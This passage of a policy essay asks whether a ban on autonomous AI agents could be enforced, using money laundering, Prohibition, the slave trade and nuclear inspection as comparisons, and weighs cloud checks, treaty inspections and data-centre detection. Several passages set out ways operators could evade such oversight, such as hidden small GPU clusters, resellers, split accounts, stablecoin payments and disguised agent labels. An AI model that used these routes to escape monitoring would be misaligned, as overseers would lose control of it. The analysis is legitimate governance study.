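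A spam seller needs a bank that is willing to break the rules, but a launderer needs only one that fails to notice a false company. Suppose each bank catches a false company 90% of the time, and a launderer tries 20 banks. If the banks' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts the company is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

### Do the rules reduce crime?

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what they recover. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

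Pol warned that the data were too poor for the findings to be definitive. Nobody has a reliable figure for the world's criminal income, and some of it never needs laundering, because a street dealer can pay for food and rent in cash. On other estimates, compliance would cost about six times what authorities recover instead of a hundred times. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities confiscate 1.1% of criminal profits, interest.co.nz reports. If that rate applied to the whole $3 trillion, authorities would recover $33 billion. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) puts financial institutions' compliance costs at $206 billion in 2023.

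Even an accurate ratio would not measure deterrence. If the rules frightened most criminals away from banks, there would be little left to seize.

*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) looked directly for effects of anti-money-laundering rules on crime. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade on a schedule set in advance, and countries make more than 85% of their improvements in the three years around an evaluation. The study therefore compared countries under evaluation with countries whose turn had not come. Recorded money-laundering cases rose by 31%, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over the next four years. This doesn't prove that the rules fail, because crime data are unreliable and four years may be too short. Better detection could also have hidden a real fall in crime by increasing the share of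 crimes recorded.

In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the wider research and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. But they found that the system helps authorities build cases against criminal enterprises. Bank records may therefore be more useful for investigating a suspect than for finding one.

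### Why banks do the job badly

Criminals' business is often profitable for banks, and penalties have not removed the incentive to accept it. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, reports that almost every large American and Western European bank has paid fines for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. Many cases involved the board of directors. The fines seem to have left the banks' share prices unchanged or even slightly higher, perhaps because investors were glad to see a case end.

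In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, one of the largest penalties. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Other banks are too cautious. If a money-transfer business earns a bank $300 a year in profit and a thorough check costs $500, the bank will close the account even if it thinks the customer is almost certainly honest. Banks have cut ties with whole countries for similar reasons. According to Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan has trouble getting international finance because it can't meet FATF's standards. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's trade fell by about 4% after an evaluation, but foreign investment rose by 8%. Stricter rules may therefore also reassure some businesses.

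### Going around the banks with stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. People can send stablecoins abroad in minutes without using a bank. *FinTech’s AML Reality, 2020–2025* (2025) describes how launderers, who move money through many accounts to hide its origin, increasingly use stablecoins. Investigators have less time to stop the money when launderers use services that transfer it from one cryptocurrency network to another.

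The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimated in January 2026 that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, of which 84%, or about $129 billion, was in stablecoins. Much of the year's growth came from Russian efforts to avoid sanctions, so the total does not measure laundering by ordinary criminals.

In 2012, software sellers who had lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues reported that too few customers would use it. More customers could pay in stablecoins today, but two companies, Tether and Circle, issue most stablecoins and can freeze the tokens in a particular account. A US law of July 2025 requires the issuers it licenses to be able to freeze tokens and to follow anti-money-laundering rules. Launderers can try to swap their tokens before an issuer freezes them, but most people still need an exchange to turn tokens into ordinary money.

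### Could payment firms stop illegal agents?

An agent that earns money needs customers, a way for them to pay and computers to run on. Payment firms would be most useful against people who sell an agent's work to the public. An investigator could pay a seller for an AI system to run a shop unsupervised for a year, then trace the payment to a bank account. Companies that sell lawful AI services could make such test purchases themselves, as the software company did.

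Card networks could also refuse payments to a country that hosted agents for foreign customers, even if its government and banks supported the trade. Large business customers could still pay in stablecoins, or by bank transfer under a vague description such as "data services".

Payment checks would do almost nothing to stop a firm from using an agent internally. Customers pay our spare-parts company for parts, so its bank would see only ordinary sales.

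Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 that let AI agents make purchases and identify themselves as agents. A bank could use that identification to look for agents that spend money without limits or approval. But pharmacies stopped labelling their sales honestly once the label began to cause them trouble, and operators of illegal agents would probably do the same. They could have the agent pay with an employee's card or use a stablecoin account, which software can control without an identity check.

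### Customer checks for cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and by the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule. The rule would not have covered American customers or most people who only run agents.

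The November 2026 export rule on chips for foreign data centres gives some cloud providers a stronger reason to find out whether their customers are Chinese. But the rule controls who gets access to the chips, regardless of what those customers use them for.

Some AI companies check customers voluntarily. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some organisations for government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models through its programming interface. But such checks are far from complete, which is why Anthropic had to disable two of its models for everyone in June 2026.

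### What can a provider see?

A cloud company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It could probably recognise the training of a leading model, because that takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. But to tell an agent from a lawful service, it would need to read the customer's instructions and results, which its contracts may not allow. Some AI chips can encrypt data while they process it, so even the owner of the data centre can't read it.

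A company that provides access to its own model sees more, because every instruction and answer normally passes through its computers. It could notice a request to run a business for the next five years. An operator could respond by splitting the work among several accounts or buying access through resellers, as Chinese companies allegedly did to copy American models.

False alarms would be a serious problem even for a good detection system. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers and 100 of them run illegal agents. If its software catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it will flag 90 violators and 1,998 lawful customers. Investigating them all would be expensive, so a provider facing heavy penalties might close all 2,088 accounts instead.

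Customers who are refused service might have no court or regulator to appeal to. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Rory Van Loo sees private firms as a promising source of help for regulators with few resources, but warns that badly designed rules would give those firms unaccountable power. An agent ban could require providers to explain a refusal and let customers appeal to an independent body, though any advance warning would give violators time to move.

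### Are the large clouds more like banks or web hosts?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. A regulator can watch three companies much more closely than thousands of banks, and someone who needs 10,000 advanced chips has few other places to get them. In this respect the large clouds resemble the three banks in the spam study. Nvidia could play a role like Visa's by refusing to supply chips to a smaller cloud company that knowingly served violators.

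The spam sellers used a few banks because all the others refused them, so closing those accounts left them with few alternatives. Cloud computing, by contrast, is concentrated because large data centres are expensive. If the three largest companies refused to host agents, smaller ones might welcome the business, including some in countries that had not joined the ban.

The answer also depends on how much computing an agent needs. An operation using thousands of chips would have trouble replacing a large cloud provider, but an agent that runs on a dozen could move to any of many small providers, much as spammers moved their websites. As the hardware needed for a given ability shrinks, more agents will be able to move this way, and Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers can reliably stop the offence will be harder to meet.

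Customer checks would also push some violators to buy their own machines, as the spare-parts company did in our original example. No cloud provider could then notice the agent.

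## Why do some bans last while others are repealed?

Banks and cloud companies will check their customers only as long as a law makes them, and a later legislature can repeal the law. A ban on AI agents might have to last for decades, under governments that had no part in passing it. Not all past bans have lasted that long. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution and repealed it less than 14 years later. But Britain banned its very profitable slave trade in 1807 and then spent 60 years forcing other countries to end theirs.

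### Did Americans drink less?

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment outlawed making, transporting and selling "intoxicating liquors". Many supporters expected beer and light wine to stay legal, but Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which ruled out ordinary beer.

Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists have to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis (a liver disease), deaths from alcoholism, drunkenness arrests and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They measured how each had changed with recorded drinking when alcohol was legal, then used that relationship to estimate drinking during Prohibition. For example, if arrests usually fell by 5% when drinking fell by 10%, a 30% drop in arrests would suggest a 60% drop in drinking. They estimated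 that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, recovered to 60–70% within several years, and hardly changed immediately after repeal.

All these measures of drinking can mislead. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, but new heavy drinkers may take decades to die. The death rate could therefore reflect the early fall in drinking but not much of the later rise. Arrests depend on how strict the police are, and poisonous bootleg alcohol could kill more people even if nobody drank more.

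The ban may not have caused the whole fall either, since cirrhosis deaths had begun to drop before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that earlier state bans had made little difference and that the national ban cut cirrhosis deaths by only about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One of Miron's explanations is that illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices barely rose.

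Prices quoted at the time don't fit that explanation well. According to the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%. The ban favoured spirits, the more compact product, just as drug bans have favoured fentanyl over heroin. Americans probably did drink less alcohol in total, but the benefit shrank over the years while gang violence and corruption in the Prohibition Bureau became obvious.

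### Why the United States gave up

Before the federal income tax began in 1913, alcohol taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue. The income tax made it possible to do without that money. But during the Depression, income tax revenue fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1933, and legalizing alcohol offered a way to raise revenue and create jobs. In the 1934 fiscal year, alcohol taxes raised $259 million, about 9% of federal tax revenue.

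The Depression probably explains the timing of repeal better than why people changed their minds about the ban. Norway ended its ban on spirits in 1927, before the Depression began. In the United States, too, many people who disapproved of drinking had learned that the ban was much harder to enforce than they had expected.

Few politicians saw the repeal of Prohibition coming. In March 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offence to five years. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the amendment, said there was as much chance of repealing it as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Any 13 of the 48 states could have blocked repeal, yet the states approved it within ten months of Congress proposing it. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) note in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that repeal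 required political concessions. States could keep their own bans, and Mississippi did so until 1966.

### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. British colonies used slave labour to produce 55% of the world's sugar. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimated what Britain lost by leaving the slave trade, freeing its own slaves and campaigning against foreign traders.

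| Source of loss, 1808–1867 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Other exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| **Total given** | **1.78%** |

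The items actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out because they thought it overlapped with supplies for the slave trade. On either total, enforcement was less than 3% of the cost. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, and estimates of its value depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mainly from disease.

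Rivals took over much of this business. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies.

### Patrols, treaties and force

Most other slave-trading countries soon agreed in principle to stop, but they resisted treaties that would have let the British navy search their ships. Without such a treaty, international law protected a country's merchant ships from search, so a slave trader could escape by flying the flag of a country that hadn't signed one, often the United States. Britain also wanted joint courts that could judge captured ships and condemn those fitted out for slaves, even if none were aboard.

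At their peak, the patrols off West Africa had 36 vessels and more than 4,000 men, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*. They freed nearly 200,000 of the estimated 3.2 million people whom traders took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863, or about 6%. Traders could have made up for that loss by charging 6% or 7% more for the remaining captives, although they also had to replace captured ships.

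The trade therefore continued for decades. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. In the late 1840s, the number shipped from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year, close to the highest ever. One reason was that in 1846 Parliament stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from British colonies. Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar for British customers and bought more slaves to do it, while the British navy was trying to stop the ships carrying them.

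The Atlantic slave trade ended when the buying countries closed their markets. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a law against the trade and began to enforce it. The number of slaves brought to Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Cuba, the last large buyer, banned imports in 1867.

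Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols had a modest effect at best and that Brazil's law made the biggest difference. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade. These findings are compatible because British pressure helped bring about Brazil's law, though Brazilian leaders had their own reasons too, such as fear of slave revolts.

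Force worked only against weaker countries. Britain backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and 1858, and it had to suspend a search treaty in 1845 because of French anger.

### Who kept paying, and why

The campaign's most reliable supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). Many believed that slavery was corrupting England and that God would punish the country for it, so they saw the campaign as a way to protect England as well as to help foreigners. They also didn't think other countries' refusal to help was a reason to stop.

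Dissenters made up about 21% of British voters after 1832. Between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart in national elections, so neither could safely ignore them. In 1841 the government tried to let in more foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell. In 1850 Parliament also rejected a proposal to withdraw the naval patrols against the African slave trade. Gwee and Tan found that moral conviction was the main reason members voted to keep the patrols.

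American prohibitionists used a similar strategy. The Anti-Saloon League backed candidates of either party who would vote against alcohol, and for years it frightened politicians in both. But the ban took alcohol away from millions of ordinary people, who eventually organised against it. Britain's ban hurt a fairly small group of planters and merchants most, and in 1833 Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's GDP, to accept emancipation. For other British people, the costs were mostly slightly higher prices and lost trade, which they opposed successfully only once, over sugar in 1846.

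### Do Americans want limits on AI?

In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

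Fewer people want to stop AI development. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, but only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

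These questions don't measure support for a ban on autonomous agents that would leave other AI services legal. Such a ban might be popular because people could keep most of what they use. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and only 33% about autonomous agents, so many might think an agent ban was aimed at the wrong problem.

How much people care about a ban may matter more than how many agree with it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025. Dissenters made up the same share of British voters, but they were willing to bring down a government over slavery. Naming AI as one of five priorities is a much weaker commitment, and far more people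 (61%) named inflation and the cost of living.

Neither party has won these voters over. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. If enough people were willing to change their vote over AI, both parties would have reason to compete for them, as British parties competed for Dissenters' votes.

### Would a government stay committed?

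Democrats regained control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which could help an AI law pass. But economic issues hurt the president's party most, according to CBS News (2026). Large majorities of voters also opposed new data centres in their communities (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). These voters may not care whether a data centre runs agents or other services, and might be satisfied if the company built it somewhere else.

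President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He could veto a ban, and Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Even if a ban passed, a later Congress could repeal it, or a later president could withdraw the United States from a treaty, as Japan withdrew from the International Whaling Commission.

Britain could keep up its campaign against the slave trade on its own because it had the strongest navy and could threaten Brazil. The United States and China can't coerce each other in this way, so a global ban on autonomous AI agents would need both governments to stay committed.

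The economic loss might also be larger than Britain's. At the 8% discount rate in RAND's model, losing 1.78% of national income every year for 60 years is equivalent to a single loss at the start of about 22% of a year's income, if we ignore growth. In our earlier example, replacing agents with supervised services cost a country 30% to 70% of a year's output. Supporters of a ban would have to persuade voters to accept that loss even as voters saw faster growth in any country that allowed agents.

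### Would daily use destroy support for a ban?

One argument that a ban wouldn't last is that the more than one billion people who use AI would defend it, as drinkers defended alcohol. So far, using AI doesn't seem to turn people against regulation. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 66% of all Americans. But people can support regulation more easily before it takes something away from them, and frequent users were also more hopeful than anxious about AI.

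Whether a ban on AI agents lasts depends largely on which agents it covers. If it covered any assistant that could answer email or rebook a flight without a person approving each step, millions of users might feel as cheated as the drinkers who had expected Prohibition to spare beer. A ban on only open-ended agents would fall hardest on a smaller group of companies and enthusiasts. That group will grow while agents remain legal, so delay could make a ban harder to sustain.

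### Would an early disaster create lasting support?

A successful ban on agents would have few visible benefits, because people wouldn't see the catastrophes it prevented. They could see the captives whom the British navy freed from slave ships. Some supporters of a ban on agents might therefore expect an early disaster to persuade the public, provided it was serious enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from.

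Public opinion can change quickly. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 11% in August 2026 to 21% in early October, after warnings about rogue AI agents. That concern might also fade if nothing else goes wrong.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors and shut the last one in 2023. Japan, where the accident happened, had stopped all its reactors by late 2013 but began restarting them in 2015, partly because imported fuel was expensive. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement before the accident, which probably helped its policy last.

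An AI disaster might not lead to an agent ban. If a criminal had instructed the agent, voters might demand harsher punishment for misuse rather than a ban. A frightened government might also want more agents of its own to defend against the next attack.

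## How large would the enforcement burden of an agent ban be?

Voters are more likely to keep supporting a ban if it is cheap to enforce. The cost of enforcing a ban on AI agents would depend on how high the chance of catching a violator had to be, and on how many places inspectors would have to watch to reach that chance.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a violator gains G if nobody notices the violation and loses S if the authorities discover it. If the chance of discovery is p, the violator expects to gain (1 − p)G and lose pS. Breaking the ban therefore doesn't pay if

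pS ≥ (1 − p)G

which rearranges to

p ≥ G/(G + S)

When the authorities discover a violation, they confiscate the gain and take a further amount, S. The table shows the chance of detection needed when S is $1 billion.

| Gain if undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% |
| $100 million | 9% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 91% |

If the chance of detection is 25%, as Epoch AI assumed for chip smuggling, the penalty must be at least three times the potential gain to deter a violation. A company that could gain $10 billion would have to risk losing at least $30 billion.

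Deterrence depends on how likely violators think they are to be caught. The Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 for very small savings, apparently because they thought nobody would notice.

### Why the punishment may be too small

A start-up with $50 million in assets could lose only $50 million to a $1 billion fine. If it could gain $100 million from an illegal agent, deterring it would require a 67% chance of detection, rather than the 9% that would be enough if it could pay the full fine.

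Prison can make up some of the difference. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules for it.

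The bill could cover many agents, although it doesn't target them specifically. Reason reports that it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI.

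Governments are harder to punish than companies, because one country's courts generally can't fine another country's government. S has to come from sanctions, lost access to technology or military force. In our earlier example, a large country that gave up agents lost 30% to 70% of a year's output. If it could regain all of that by cheating and had a 25% chance of getting caught, the punishment would have to cost it between 0.9 and 2.1 years of output. At a 90% chance, 3% to 8% of a year's output would be enough. A secret programme would regain less of the lost output, because a country couldn't use agents throughout its economy without anyone noticing.

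Violators also benefit from acting quickly. If inspectors have a 25% chance of finding an agent in a year, they have only about a 7% chance of finding it in three months. To deter an operator who needed just three months to collect the full gain, the potential loss would have to be 13 times that gain. If a government gained a decisive military advantage in that time, perhaps nobody could punish it.

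### The most detailed draft treaty

Because punishment has these limits, most proposals for restricting AI concentrate on detection. The most detailed is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

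The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its executive council. A technical body would run inspections and update the limits, and either government could veto its decisions.

The draft would ban AI training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs of more than 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

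Governments would enforce these limits by moving every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the rules with a smaller cluster would be slow. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

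Limits on chips would gradually stop working if developers learned to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore restricts research that would speed up this decline. They think these restrictions are feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, whom officials could interview. Whistleblowers would get asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project and see who accepts.

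If a country or company broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* says members could use cyber or military force against a facility developing superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after trying other methods. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to help remove its capacity to build superintelligence.

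The draft requires the whole executive council to consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, which is a weakness because the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about its biological weapons. A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and the draft also relies on each country's intelligence services, which don't need permission.

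### What would an agent ban need in addition?

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI models, so they could keep running agents on them. Someone could run an agent on a trillion-parameter model without telling anyone, because the model needs at least 13 H100s and the cluster could stay below the limit of 16.

An agent ban would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues say this would require "more invasive measures", which is one reason they want to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. It may be too late to stop agents at that stage, since companies already sell them and the weights of capable models are public.

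*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. It suggests keeping the weights in a very secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This could work for new models, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

Some technical methods for enforcing training limits would also do little to enforce an agent ban. For example, Scher and Thiergart propose slowing the connections between groups of chips so that they can still carry a model's written answers but are too slow for the groups to train a large model together. This method couldn't block agents while allowing lawful AI services, because both produce text.

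Inspectors would therefore need access to users' instructions and the system's responses, which could contain trade secrets, medical data or military plans. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that every additional measure to reassure a rival may reveal valuable information. Governments might refuse to let inspectors read their messages even if they allowed them to count chips.

### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

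*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews methods for finding undeclared data centres. It concludes that inspectors can usually find a site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in these images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

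A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and uses about as much electricity as many ordinary businesses. Small sites also employ fewer people, so there are fewer potential informants. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may become quite difficult. Their proposed treaty would give governments one day to register clusters above 10,000 and two years to register the smallest clusters it covers.

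Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they note that there is little research on this. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than outside researchers can.

Company announcements aren't a reliable substitute for searching for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with satellite images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, said that many smaller sites may go unreported and could together provide a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*.

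Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips, because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

A violator could also split a large training run across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this makes inspections less effective, though whistleblowers and records of chip sales would still help. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion is less reassuring for an agent ban, because sites that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while separate agents can run at a thousand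 sites that have no contact with one another.

### What about countries that refuse to join?

MIRI accepts that a treaty can't eliminate the danger unless every country joins, but argues that it could still work if the coalition of countries that did join controlled the supply of chips. Non-members couldn't buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and their existing chips would wear out. Members would have to stop their citizens from helping with banned research abroad. The coalition could also refuse to import AI services from non-members and offer its members access to its computers.

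MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how to treat a country that stays outside a ban. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and then faced severe sanctions. The sanctions may have discouraged other countries from following it, but North Korea still has the weapons.

Like other chip controls, this strategy would do more to stop people training new models than to stop them running agents. A country outside the coalition could run agents for years on the chips it already had. An import ban would deprive it of many foreign customers if the coalition could detect when its own companies were using agents hosted abroad.

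### An estimate for three cases

The enforcement burden depends heavily on how many chips a dangerous agent needs. The table compares three possibilities, with capacity in H100-equivalents. Its last column shows which figures are assumptions.

| | 10,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips | $300 million | $3 million | $480,000 | Assumes $30,000 each |
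| Sites to watch | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 million | First two rounded from estimates; third assumed |
| Inspectors per site | 10 | 2 | 0.04 | Assumed |
| Total inspectors | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | Calculated |
| Cost of inspectors per year | $4 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion | Assumes $400,000 each, with equipment |
| Evasion gain per violator | $1 billion | $5.1 million | $0.9 million | First assumed; others from the spare-parts example |
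| Further loss if caught | $10 billion | $10 million | $2 million | Assumed |
| Chance of detection needed | 9% | 34% | 31% | Calculated |
| Lawful sites wrongly flagged per year | 20 | 400 | 20,000 | Assumes 2% of sites |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Companies have built many more since then. Nobody has counted the places that could hold 16 chips, but there are probably more than a million, since they would include ordinary offices.

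The assumed gain is larger where an agent needs more chips, because nobody would hide $300 million of equipment to earn $1 million. The assumed loss is larger too, since larger companies own more. A government could gain far more than the assumed gain in any of the three cases.

If agents need 10,000 chips, enforcing a ban looks manageable. Ten inspectors per site are enough to keep two on duty at all times. The $4 billion cost is about 21 times the 2025 budget of the bureau that enforces US chip controls, but small compared with what large economies might lose by giving up agents. Most of the lawful users affected would be customers of large cloud companies, which already keep detailed records. Inspectors would probably easily reach a 9% chance of detection, but deterring a government would take a much higher one.

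If the threshold were 100 chips, inspectors would have to monitor banks, universities and medium-sized companies. Two inspectors per site would have to rely heavily on automatic records, and it is hard to say whether they would catch a third of violators.

In the 16-chip case, the $16 billion estimate covers only one visit a year to each site, with each pair of inspectors visiting 50 sites. A visit would show what the computers were doing that day. Giving each of the 1 million sites its own two inspectors, as in the 100-chip case, would take 2 million people and cost $800 billion a year. Even if only one site in 1,000 broke the ban and inspectors caught 90% of the violators, 100 illegal agents would remain.

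These cases could also follow one another. If the amount of hardware an agent needs falls 4.7-fold a year, as in our earlier example, an agent that needs 10,000 chips today will need 100 in about three years and 16 in just over four. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use for training, it would reach 100 chips in about four years and 16 in about six. A ban on research might slow this decline, though researchers in countries outside the treaty could continue.

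### Does AI resemble drugs or nuclear material?

If agents need only 16 chips, it is reasonable to compare them with drugs. Drug buyers and sellers both want the sale, so neither is likely to call the police, and many drugs can be made in a small room. Cocaine got cheaper despite harsher punishment, and an illegal agent would be even easier to replace than a seized drug.

CFCs and nuclear material are better comparisons if agents need vast data centres. Uranium enrichment and AI training both need specialised equipment that few suppliers make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, which is comparable to the 1,000 data centres in our estimate.

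But nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and fuel for most power stations is far less enriched than uranium for a bomb. AI inspectors would have no instrument to tell whether a computer is running a service or an agent. Companies also have little reason to build a bomb secretly, because it would earn them no money.

The nuclear record is good but not perfect. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them too. The world has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive even one superintelligence.

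Much of the disagreement is therefore about which agents are dangerous. If the danger comes only from models that nobody has trained yet, governments could concentrate on large data centres, and a ban might hold for years. If agents running on today's public models are already too dangerous to allow, governments already face the 16-chip case.

### Could AI services do the policing?

Drexler suggested that AI services could protect people from stray agents. Such services could also make inspections much cheaper. If a service could read a site's records for $2,000 a year, checking a million sites would cost $2 billion a year, compared with $800 billion for two human inspectors at each. If the service wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sites instead of 2%, human inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate instead of 20,000.

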